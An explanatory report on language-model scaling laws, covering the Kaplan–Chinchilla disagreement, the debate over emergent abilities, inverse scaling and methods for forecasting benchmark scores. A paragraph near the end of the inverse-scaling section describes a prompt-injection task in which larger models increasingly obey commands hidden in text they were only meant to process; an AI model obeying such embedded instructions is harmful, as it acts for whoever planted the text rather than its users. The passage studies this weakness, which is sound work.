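All these losses also come from models trained on one dataset, MassiveText, which is DeepMind's collection of web pages, books, news and code. Hoffmann and colleagues also used their own tokenizer, so the 1.97 nats can't be compared directly with the loss of another developer's model.

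### The slope on the best path

The formula also says how fast the loss falls if a developer always splits compute in the best way. With compute fixed, raising N by 1 percent means lowering D by about 1 percent. This reduces the size term by α percent and increases the data term by β percent. At the best split the two changes cancel, so

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β.

Because this holds at every level of compute, the size and data terms keep a constant ratio and must shrink at the same rate. If N grows as C^a, then D grows as C^(1−a), and equal rates require αa = β(1 − a). Solving this gives a = β/(α + β), or 0.51. Both terms, and hence the whole reducible loss, fall as

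C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.18).

Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third (10^(−0.18) ≈ 0.66), so halving it takes about 50 times as much compute.

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was 0.050, or 0.057 before they adjusted for batch size. Most of the difference from 0.18 comes from the floor, which their power law leaves out. When the total loss is 2.7 nats and the floor is 1.82, only about a third of the loss is reducible. A decline of C^(−0.18) in that third looks like a decline of about C^(−0.058) in the total. Closer to the floor, at Chinchilla's 1.97 nats, the same calculation gives an exponent of 0.014.

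Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested this explanation by simulation. They used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had studied, counted parameters the same way as that study, and fitted a power law with no floor. The exponent was 0.069 with the corrected constants and 0.066 with the original ones, fairly close to 0.057. The Kaplan and Chinchilla papers therefore describe similar behaviour at small scale and differ mainly in their predictions for larger scales.

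The figure of a third isn't universal. In their own, smaller experiments, Porian and colleagues fitted a power law with a floor and found an exponent of about 0.1, or a fall of only a fifth for each tenfold increase in compute.

### Why the two rules disagreed

The large difference between the two papers' advice on model size is harder to explain. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise it over a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, designed for about 130 billion tokens, for all their models. Measuring the loss partway through such a run makes short training look worse than it is, because a run designed to end at that point would already have lowered its learning rate. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this distorted the comparison between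 size and data. They also pointed out that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the relation curves slightly as models grow.

They had shown that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split, so their explanation was plausible but unproven. Porian and colleagues tested it by recreating Kaplan's set-up and correcting one feature at a time, in more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. The table gives the exponent a in "best size grows as C^a", measured on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web text.

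| Training set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 |
| Counts the output layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortens the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matches learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tunes batch size and optimizer settings, without decay | 0.50 |

The starting value of 0.84 is higher than the commonly cited 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' runs gave 0.88 before they corrected for batch size.

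The largest correction came from counting the compute used by the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. This layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for about 10 percent of total compute in the larger models of these experiments but about 90 percent in the smallest, so leaving it out made small models appear to need much less compute than they did. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. The best stopping point for a small model could come before its warm-up had finished, so small models needed more data than they otherwise would have. The fixed batch size also left small models with only a few hundred updates, which was probably too few.

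Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length barely changed the exponent, and the last set-up reached 0.50 without any decay. These results are strong evidence against Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation of the disagreement, although decay did lower the loss.

Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mainly through algebra. They started from the Chinchilla formula, excluded the embeddings, and restricted the models to Kaplan's range of sizes. The best model size then appeared to grow as C^0.78 with the corrected constants and C^0.74 with the original ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The true relation without embeddings is a curve, but it looks like a straight line over a short range. They also trained five tiny models and got exponents of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

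Pearce and Song call the way of counting the primary cause, while Porian and colleagues found that warm-up and tuning also mattered. The two accounts are compatible, because Pearce and Song were explaining the exponent of 0.73, which Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected for batch size. Porian and colleagues' evidence is more direct, because they retrained models at about the scale of the 2020 work. In both accounts, the faults affected small models most and would have faded as models grew. But Kaplan and colleagues extended a line fitted to small models, so the error carried over into their advice about large ones.

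The Chinchilla result appears to hold despite a similar counting error. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper don't match the dimensions it lists for the same networks. Under a standard formula, all 50 models differ from their stated size, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. The fitted constants hardly changed whichever counts they used, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

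Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately introduced errors into the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but the ratio still stays constant as compute grows. Adding the same number of parameters to every model makes the ratio rise with compute, because the addition is a much larger share of a small model, and subtracting parameters makes it fall. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly like subtracting the same number from every model, which fits the explanation of Kaplan's result. They conclude that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla rule. Their tests show that the rule holds despite sizeable mistakes in counting parameters, but because they refitted the 2022 experiments, they can't show whether it holds for other data or training methods.

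### Limited, repeated and better data

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their equal-compute experiments on two other kinds of text. The best model size grew with compute, C, as C^0.50 on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and as C^0.53 on computer code from GitHub. So the balance between model size and data seems fairly stable across kinds of text, as long as the model sees each token only once.

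Under the Chinchilla rule, the amount of text a training run needs grows with the square root of compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens and a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the text required will double every year, far faster than the stock of web text grows.

A developer who runs out of text can still enlarge the model, but this reduces only the size term. With a single pass over 1 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a loss of at least 1.90 nats for a model of any size. Muennighoff and colleagues found that four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh data. If they were fully as good, the limit would drop to about 1.87 nats. Further passes help less and less, so the loss levels off well above the 1.82 nats that unlimited fresh text would allow.

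Better data can also lower the loss reached with a given amount of compute, and may change the best split between model size and data. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in 2024 that the two should grow roughly in proportion, but that higher-quality text favours larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. The effect of quality is hard to separate from that of repeating data. On the OpenWebText2 collection, DeepSeek found an exponent of 0.58 for model size and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues found 0.52 on the same text, and suspect that DeepSeek's larger runs went through the collection's roughly 30 billion tokens more than once.

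### What a compute total says about loss

For a given training method and supply of data, the amount of compute limits how low the loss can go. By the corrected formula, the minimum is about 2.14 nats with 10^22 FLOP and about 1.97 with 7.2 × 10^23. A model's loss can also be higher than the minimum for its compute. Developers would accept this deliberately with the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model, to save on running costs, and it happened with Gopher because its developers followed a mistaken rule. A threshold of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would cover the 8-billion-parameter model but not Chinchilla, although Chinchilla has the lower predicted loss. Low compute is therefore better evidence of a high loss than high compute is of a low one, and even low compute is reliable evidence only until methods or data improve.

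## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow? (2022–2024)

A developer can use the Chinchilla formula to predict roughly what loss a planned model will reach, but not which tasks it will be able to do at that loss. In June 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a survey by Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance as models grew, then rose well above it. The survey defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models." By this definition, nobody could have predicted the ability by extending the trend in smaller models' scores.

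### Scores that left chance

Most of the cases used few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved examples and then answers a new question without further training. One test involved adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, at 13 billion parameters, and then did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at about 10^23 FLOP. On the MMLU exam questions, GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP scored far above chance.

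The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, still scored no better than chance. Brown and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3's design might be at fault and that a model able to read text in both directions might do better. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, then beat chance without that design change, so scale was enough in this case.

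Some techniques also began to work only once models reached a certain size. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, was no better than asking for the answer directly until models were trained with about 10^23 FLOP.

These figures are less precise than they look. The two largest GPT-3 models differ in compute by a factor of about 13, and the two largest PaLM models by a factor of about 9. If scores rise within a gap that wide, the graph shows a step even if the rise was gradual. The compute at which an ability appears also varies. On 14 tasks where the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models scored near chance, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance with fewer parameters and less compute, perhaps because its training data was better.

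People concerned with safety were alarmed because harmful abilities might also appear suddenly. A developer could test a model for skill at designing weapons and find none, yet the next model might have it. The survey lists inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as possible examples. It also notes that even the largest models still performed at chance on dozens of tasks, any of which later models might suddenly become able to do. People later raised this argument in debates about regulating AI by compute.

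### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a less alarming explanation. A model can improve steadily while its score jumps, if the scoring rule gives no credit for partial success. Suppose that an answer is n tokens long, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

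P(all correct) = p^n.

For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising accuracy per token from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the all-or-nothing score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 adds nearly 80, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout. A small test exaggerates the contrast. On 100 questions, a model at 0.50 would get none right about nine times out of ten, and would appear to have no ability. Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but assuming that they are still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

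Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden, but for a different reason. The usual scoring rule gives one point if the model assigns the highest probability to the correct option and zero otherwise. A model could raise the correct option's probability from 10 to 30 percent without gaining a point if another option still had a higher probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance (the number of tokens to change, add or delete to correct the answer), performance improved smoothly. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest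 model gave fully correct answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

Their evidence from BIG-bench was less direct, because they had only the published scores for most models, not the outputs. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities on a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. Most of BIG-bench's 39 preferred rules showed no emergence. LaMDA's outputs were available, and its jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities a model gives to the options.

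They also warned that some jumps could be luck, since BIG-bench offers so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family. They put the number at about a million. The figures they give (220 tasks, 40 rules and 10 families) multiply to only 88,000, but that is still enough combinations that some jumps could be luck.

Finally, they created jumps in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained autoencoders, which compress an image and then rebuild it, and found that the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got similar jumps from networks that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only when every character in a set was right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that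 scoring rules produced every jump in the 2022 survey.

### What changing the score leaves unexplained

Schaeffer and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and many people considered the matter settled. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts." In the paper, he and his colleagues were more cautious, writing that they did not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

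For safety, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one. An attacker who completes 49 of the 50 steps in a computer intrusion may gain nothing. If all 50 steps must work and errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.5 percent when each step works 90 percent of the time, 8 percent at 95 percent, and about 60 percent at 99 percent. A smoother score would show that the model had been improving all along, but the attacks would still begin to succeed over a narrow range of improvement.

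If the scoring-rule explanation is right, evaluators might get early warning of an ability by measuring how reliably small models perform each step and estimating when a larger model will complete the whole task. But a small error in per-step reliability can change the estimate considerably. Over 50 steps, 95 percent reliability gives an 8 percent chance of success, while 97 percent gives 22 percent. Evaluators would also have to know which task to watch, and the formula doesn't account for a real attacker's ability to retry a failed step or do it by hand.

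Sharp rises in multiple-choice scores are harder to dismiss as artifacts of measurement. A model's answer to a single question flips abruptly from wrong to right, but a benchmark score averages thousands of questions. If the flips came at very different levels of compute, the average would rise smoothly. A sharp rise therefore suggests that many questions became answerable at about the same level of compute, which the scoring rule alone doesn't explain.

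The 2022 survey had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six BIG-bench tasks, it found that the loss on the correct answers improved even while scores stayed near chance. But it called the scoring rule at best an incomplete explanation for the jumps, because many of them occurred in classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. The smooth improvement in loss also hadn't made it possible to predict when the scores would rise.

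### A threshold in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models' test scores with their pre-training loss instead of their size or training compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and tested each one about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same basic design.

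Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same on each of 12 tests. When they plotted scores against compute instead, models of different sizes followed separate curves on most tests. Compute, which is used as a proxy for loss, therefore predicts ability less well than loss itself.

On eight of the tests, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of exam questions in Chinese), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The threshold was about the same for all four tests and for all three large models, although the biggest had more than twenty times as many parameters as the smallest.

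None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four tests. By the 6ND formula, training each one took at most 9 × 10^21 FLOP. This agrees well with the earlier finding that models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less scored no better than chance on MMLU.

Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability assigned to the correct option stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold, just as accuracy did. The Brier score improved earlier, but this early improvement didn't mean that the models were learning the answers. Consider a model that knows nothing and always chooses option A with complete confidence. On questions with four options it is right a quarter of the time, and its average Brier score is 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns to give each option a probability of 25 percent, the score falls to

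(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

The score has halved, but the model still can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues found that their models scored below 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold. They suspect something similar happened with the LaMDA results, where they estimate that only the largest model beat chance on the Brier score. Their estimate assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, which Du and colleagues inferred from the values in a graph.

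They raise a related objection to using the loss on correct answers as a smooth measure. A model can learn to assign more probability to every plausible answer, right or wrong, so a lower loss on the right answer needn't mean the model has become better at choosing it.

So continuous measures did not remove the threshold, at least on these two tests. But Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat and then rose gradually, rather than jumping, as the loss fell further, so a developer who tested often enough during training would see the ability grow. The developer could have used a scaling law to predict how much compute it would take to reach a loss of 2.2, but could not have predicted from the scores of models with a loss above 2.2 that improvement would start there.

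Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2 applies only to their own text and tokenizer. They don't know why these four tests have a threshold, but they think difficulty is the reason. The test format is unlikely to be the cause, since scores on a reading test with the same kind of multiple-choice questions improved from the start. They also caution that larger models may not bring further thresholds.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) is a clearer counterexample to the view that emergence is only an effect of how tasks are scored. It describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, which rises with the problem's difficulty. This shows that a real jump in ability is possible, though the problem is artificial and the jump depends on depth rather than on compute itself.

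Later work has not fully settled the question. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the literature that carefully chosen measures reduce irregular scaling but don't eliminate it, and cites a 2025 finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably. It also cites evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even when their designs and tokenizers differ, which extends Du and colleagues' main result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The scoring rule probably explains most of the jumps in arithmetic, where answers are several tokens long, but it doesn't explain those on MMLU well.

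Part of the disagreement is about what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later survey, asks whether the word should apply to an ability that jumps on one measure but grows smoothly on another. For a regulator, the label matters less than whether anyone could have forecast the ability from smaller models, which depends on having the right measure beforehand.

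### When bigger models do worse

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, whereas in emergence they do as well or better. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks and tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. They received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. People who checked samples of the winning tasks agreed with the intended answers at least 98 percent of the time, so unclear questions don't explain the larger models' failures.

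In one winning task, the model must complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in the word "heavy". Larger models are more likely to choose "fonder", because they have learned the proverb better. Another task adds "not" to ordinary questions, so that the model must choose, for example, what a beagle is not. Small models answer roughly at random, while many larger ones pick "dog" because they have learned enough to answer the original question but not to handle the negation. McKenzie and colleagues traced other failures to models imitating human mistakes in the training text, and to solved examples that happened to suggest the wrong rule.

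Scores can fall as models grow even when no ability is lost. In one logical inference task, small models scored close to 100 percent and large ones close to zero. But the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a small model could have got full marks without any logic by always answering yes.

Some of these trends reversed again. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, scores fell and then recovered as models grew, and on one they rose throughout. Wei and colleagues suggest, without having tested it directly, that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the distractor and so get the real task wrong, and large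 models can ignore the distractor.

On several of the six tasks where performance recovered, the largest PaLM model still did no better than the smallest, and McKenzie and colleagues question whether three of the six should count as recoveries at all. GPT-4 did well on several of the contest's tasks but scored below every GPT-3 model on the proverbs. Results also depend on the prompt. Adding a single solved example ended the steady decline on all four of PaLM's remaining inverse-scaling tasks.

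Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse, across the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. These problems make up 3.9 to 11.3 percent of each benchmark. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they use more compute to answer.

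These failures are mostly small, and McKenzie and colleagues withheld their larger prizes because no entry showed convincingly that serious real-world harm would follow. Prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that a model is only supposed to process, has the clearest bearing on security. In the contest's version, the model had to repeat or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands in them. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP as models learned to do the task, then worsened because larger models were better at following instructions and began to obey the hidden commands. McKenzie and colleagues expected this weakness to keep growing with scale unless developers trained models to distinguish instructions from other text.

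## Forecasting test scores before training (from 2023)

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to forecast a large model's abilities in advance, and described it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers first forecast GPT-4's loss on internal code kept out of the training data. They fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and extended the curve to GPT-4. The forecast came very close to the final loss.

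To forecast an ability, they used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems in which a program counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. The small models in this case had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI estimated each model's pass rate on each problem, meaning the share of its attempts that worked, and found that the average of the negative logarithms fell roughly as a power law of compute:

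−mean log(pass rate) = a · C^(−k)

The logarithm shows progress long before a model solves a problem reliably, because an improvement from 0.1 to 1 percent changes it as much as one from 10 to 100 percent. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so OpenAI could use only problems that the small models had solved at least once in many attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by difficulty. The report gives no figure for the error, but it shows the forecast for the third-easiest group, which was very accurate. It describes the forecasts for the other groups as almost as good, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

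OpenAI registered these forecasts before training finished, so it could not have adjusted them to fit the result. Leaving out the 15 problems is a bigger weakness than the miss on the easy ones. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will fail 1,000 times in a row about nine times out of ten, and its developer can't then distinguish it from a model that will never solve the problem. The method could not forecast performance on the hardest problems, which were the closest in HumanEval to an ability that small models lack.

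The report also describes a trend that GPT-4 reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, one of the winning tasks in the inverse scaling contest, a model reads about a bet and must say whether it was a good decision given the odds. In the solved examples, every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, but in the question the model must answer, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins. OpenAI's earlier models did worse as they grew, because they judged by the outcome. Extending that trend would have predicted a lower score for GPT-4, but it got nearly every question right.

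OpenAI's small models and its target differed in compute by a factor of 1,000, which is a large gap for this kind of forecast. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tests a similar formula by fitting it to the models in a set that used less compute and predicting the score of the one that used the most. The forecasts were useful when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. When the fit included only smaller models, the error grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. This result comes from one set of models on one benchmark, so the limit could differ for other models or benchmarks.

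### Two steps from compute to accuracy

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test is hard to extrapolate because it stays near chance in small models, climbs as models grow, and then levels off near 100 percent. Many developers therefore forecast it in two steps. They first predict the probability the model will give to the correct answers, which changes smoothly with compute, and then use an S-shaped curve to convert that probability into accuracy.

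Meta used this method for its largest Llama 3 model. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains, Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, picked the best model size at each level of compute, and fitted a line relating compute to the loss on the correct answers. For the second step it fitted a curve of this general form:

accuracy = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

Here c is the score from guessing, L is the loss on the correct answers, L₀ is the loss at the middle of the climb, and s sets how steep the climb is.

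The shape of the curve determines how much an error in the first step matters. In an invented example with four options per question (c = 0.25), s = 10 and L₀ = 1.0, a model with a loss of 1.00 scores 62.5 percent and a model with a loss of 1.05 scores 53 percent. The same difference of 0.05 nats changes the score by less than one point when the loss is about 0.6 or 1.4, where the curve is nearly flat. So if the large model will get almost every question right, a small error in its predicted loss barely affects the forecast. But if all the small models are still near chance, their scores hardly show where the curve starts to rise or how steep it is.

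Meta dealt with this by adding the older Llama 2 models to the second step. The largest of them had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The first step extrapolated from 10^22 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of 3,800, while the second extrapolated beyond the Llama 2 models by a factor of only about 45. This assumed that accuracy depends on answer loss in the same way for both generations, although they had different training data and tokenizers.

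Meta says the forecast for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, "only slightly underestimates" the final score, and does not quantify the error. This is good evidence that the method can work over a long range, but it comes from only one test, of a kind on which language models do fairly well.

### Average scores

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, measured the errors more systematically. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, and varied the number of tokens per parameter from 5 to 640 to study over-training.

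Their formula for loss follows from Hoffmann and colleagues' if the exponents for model size and data are equal. Let M be the number of tokens per parameter. Since C = 6ND and D = MN, the model has √(C/6M) parameters and √(CM/6) training tokens. Substituting these gives

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η)) · C^(−η),

where η is half of the shared exponent. For any fixed M, the reducible loss falls with compute at the same rate. Over-training raises the line without changing its slope. With an exponent of 0.18, the value from the corrected Chinchilla fit, a model given 32 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter has a reducible loss about 20 percent above the best for its compute. A developer could reach the same loss with a little over a third of the compute by choosing a larger model.

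Gadre and colleagues fitted this formula to five small runs that together used 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. They then predicted the loss of two much larger models, each to within 0.7 percent. One had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 900 billion tokens, and the other had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 138 billion tokens. The first took about 300 times as much compute as the five small runs combined.

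They fitted a curve that predicts the average error rate on 17 tests from loss, and added a 1.4-billion-parameter model to the runs used for the fit. The table shows how far the forecasts for the 6.9-billion-parameter models missed, as a percentage of the true error rate.

| Test | Trained on C4 | Trained on RedPajama | Trained on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
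| LAMBADA | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| HellaSwag | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| Average of 17 tests | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

The average was far easier to predict than any single test. If a model's true error rate on HellaSwag were 30 percent, a forecast that was off by 82 percent would be about 55 or 5 percent. Averaging helps because errors on different tests partly cancel. If the errors were independent and of equal size, averaging 17 tests would reduce the error to about a quarter of that on one test.

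The 0.05 percent error was probably partly luck, since the same method was off by 2.94 percent with different training text and by 3.6 percent for the over-trained model. The low error also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues removed the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the error rose to 10.64 percent. That model had used about 1/24 of the target's compute by the 6ND formula, while the largest remaining model had used less than 1/200.

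They had also chosen the 17 tests from a list of 46 by keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. This was a reasonable way to remove noise, but it limited the forecasts to abilities that small models already had.

### Scores on single tests

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tests for a predictable trend, meaning a straight-line relation between the score and a simple transformation of the loss. They found a close fit for 18 tests, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

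Lourie and colleagues also found that changing details of the set-up could reverse trends. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure every model's loss on the same held-out collection. When the team measured loss on C4, models trained on RedPajama did better than models trained on C4 at the same loss on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did better at the same loss, even though the test scores hadn't changed.

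Magnusson and colleagues separately used ten of the same tests, and three of these showed different trends in the two sets of experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but improved steadily in Magnusson and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Gadre and colleagues offered fewer answer choices. The trend on BoolQ was not visible in Magnusson and colleagues' models because their losses covered too narrow a range.

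Later that year Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They skipped the loss altogether and fitted accuracy directly to compute, in 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they proposed

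−log Q = A / C^α,

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero and a perfect model scores one. This resembles OpenAI's formula for GPT-4, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms over problems, while Krajewski and colleagues took the logarithm of the average.

With only two constants, the formula can describe an S-shaped curve, where gains are small at first, largest around the middle, and smaller again near the top. If a model scores 1 percent and α is 0.2, successive tenfold increases in compute would raise its score to 5.5, 16, 31, 48, 63 and 75 percent.

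Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across 12 tests, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve with an extra bend had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points, although it was more accurate on half of the tests.

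In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger misses to the second step amplifying errors from the first. This is plausible, particularly for tests where the model is in the steep part of the S-shaped curve. But they fitted both steps to the same small models, whereas Meta had older and larger models to help fit the second. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Meta would have done better with a direct formula.

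### Why the results disagree

The papers studied different tests and different models. Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models, 95 of which had 411 million parameters or fewer. Models of that size score near chance on many of the 46 tests, and a test on which most models score near chance will show either no trend or a sudden improvement. Krajewski and colleagues chose 12 popular tests, trained larger models, and fitted their formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. Their training text was also 15 percent code and 10 percent mathematics, so their models could learn the skills that the coding and mathematics tests measure.

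Similar models trained only on C4, a dataset of general web text, stayed at chance on code and mathematics, though their scores on eight other tests still followed the power law. So the regular relation between compute and accuracy holds for a given mix of data, and the same amount of compute can produce some programming skill or none, depending on the data.

Krajewski and colleagues also held more of the set-up constant, because their main formula applies to models with the same training data, design and ratio of tokens to parameters. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on three different collections by their loss on a fourth kind of text, and the choice of that text can change the result. Finally, Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular because a straight line doesn't fit it, while Krajewski and colleagues' formula can fit one if the data include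 enough of the rise.

The two findings are compatible. A developer who keeps one training recipe and already sees progress on a test can expect an error of a few points when predicting the score at several times the compute. Someone who picks a test at random from a long list and has results only from small models will more often than not find no trend to extend. Running the Apple recipe on all 46 tests would show how much each of these differences matters, but neither paper does this.

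Other work supports the explanation that data matters most. *Small-Scale Experiments*, by Lourie and colleagues, cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss. This fits the reversals on CoQA, where the data changed. It also limits what a regulator can infer from loss, because competing developers train on different and mostly secret text.

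*Small-Scale Experiments* also suggests that some of the irregularity comes from badly tuned small models. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters, used them to predict the loss of a 268-million-parameter model, and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could not see a scaling law. With 64, it was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256.

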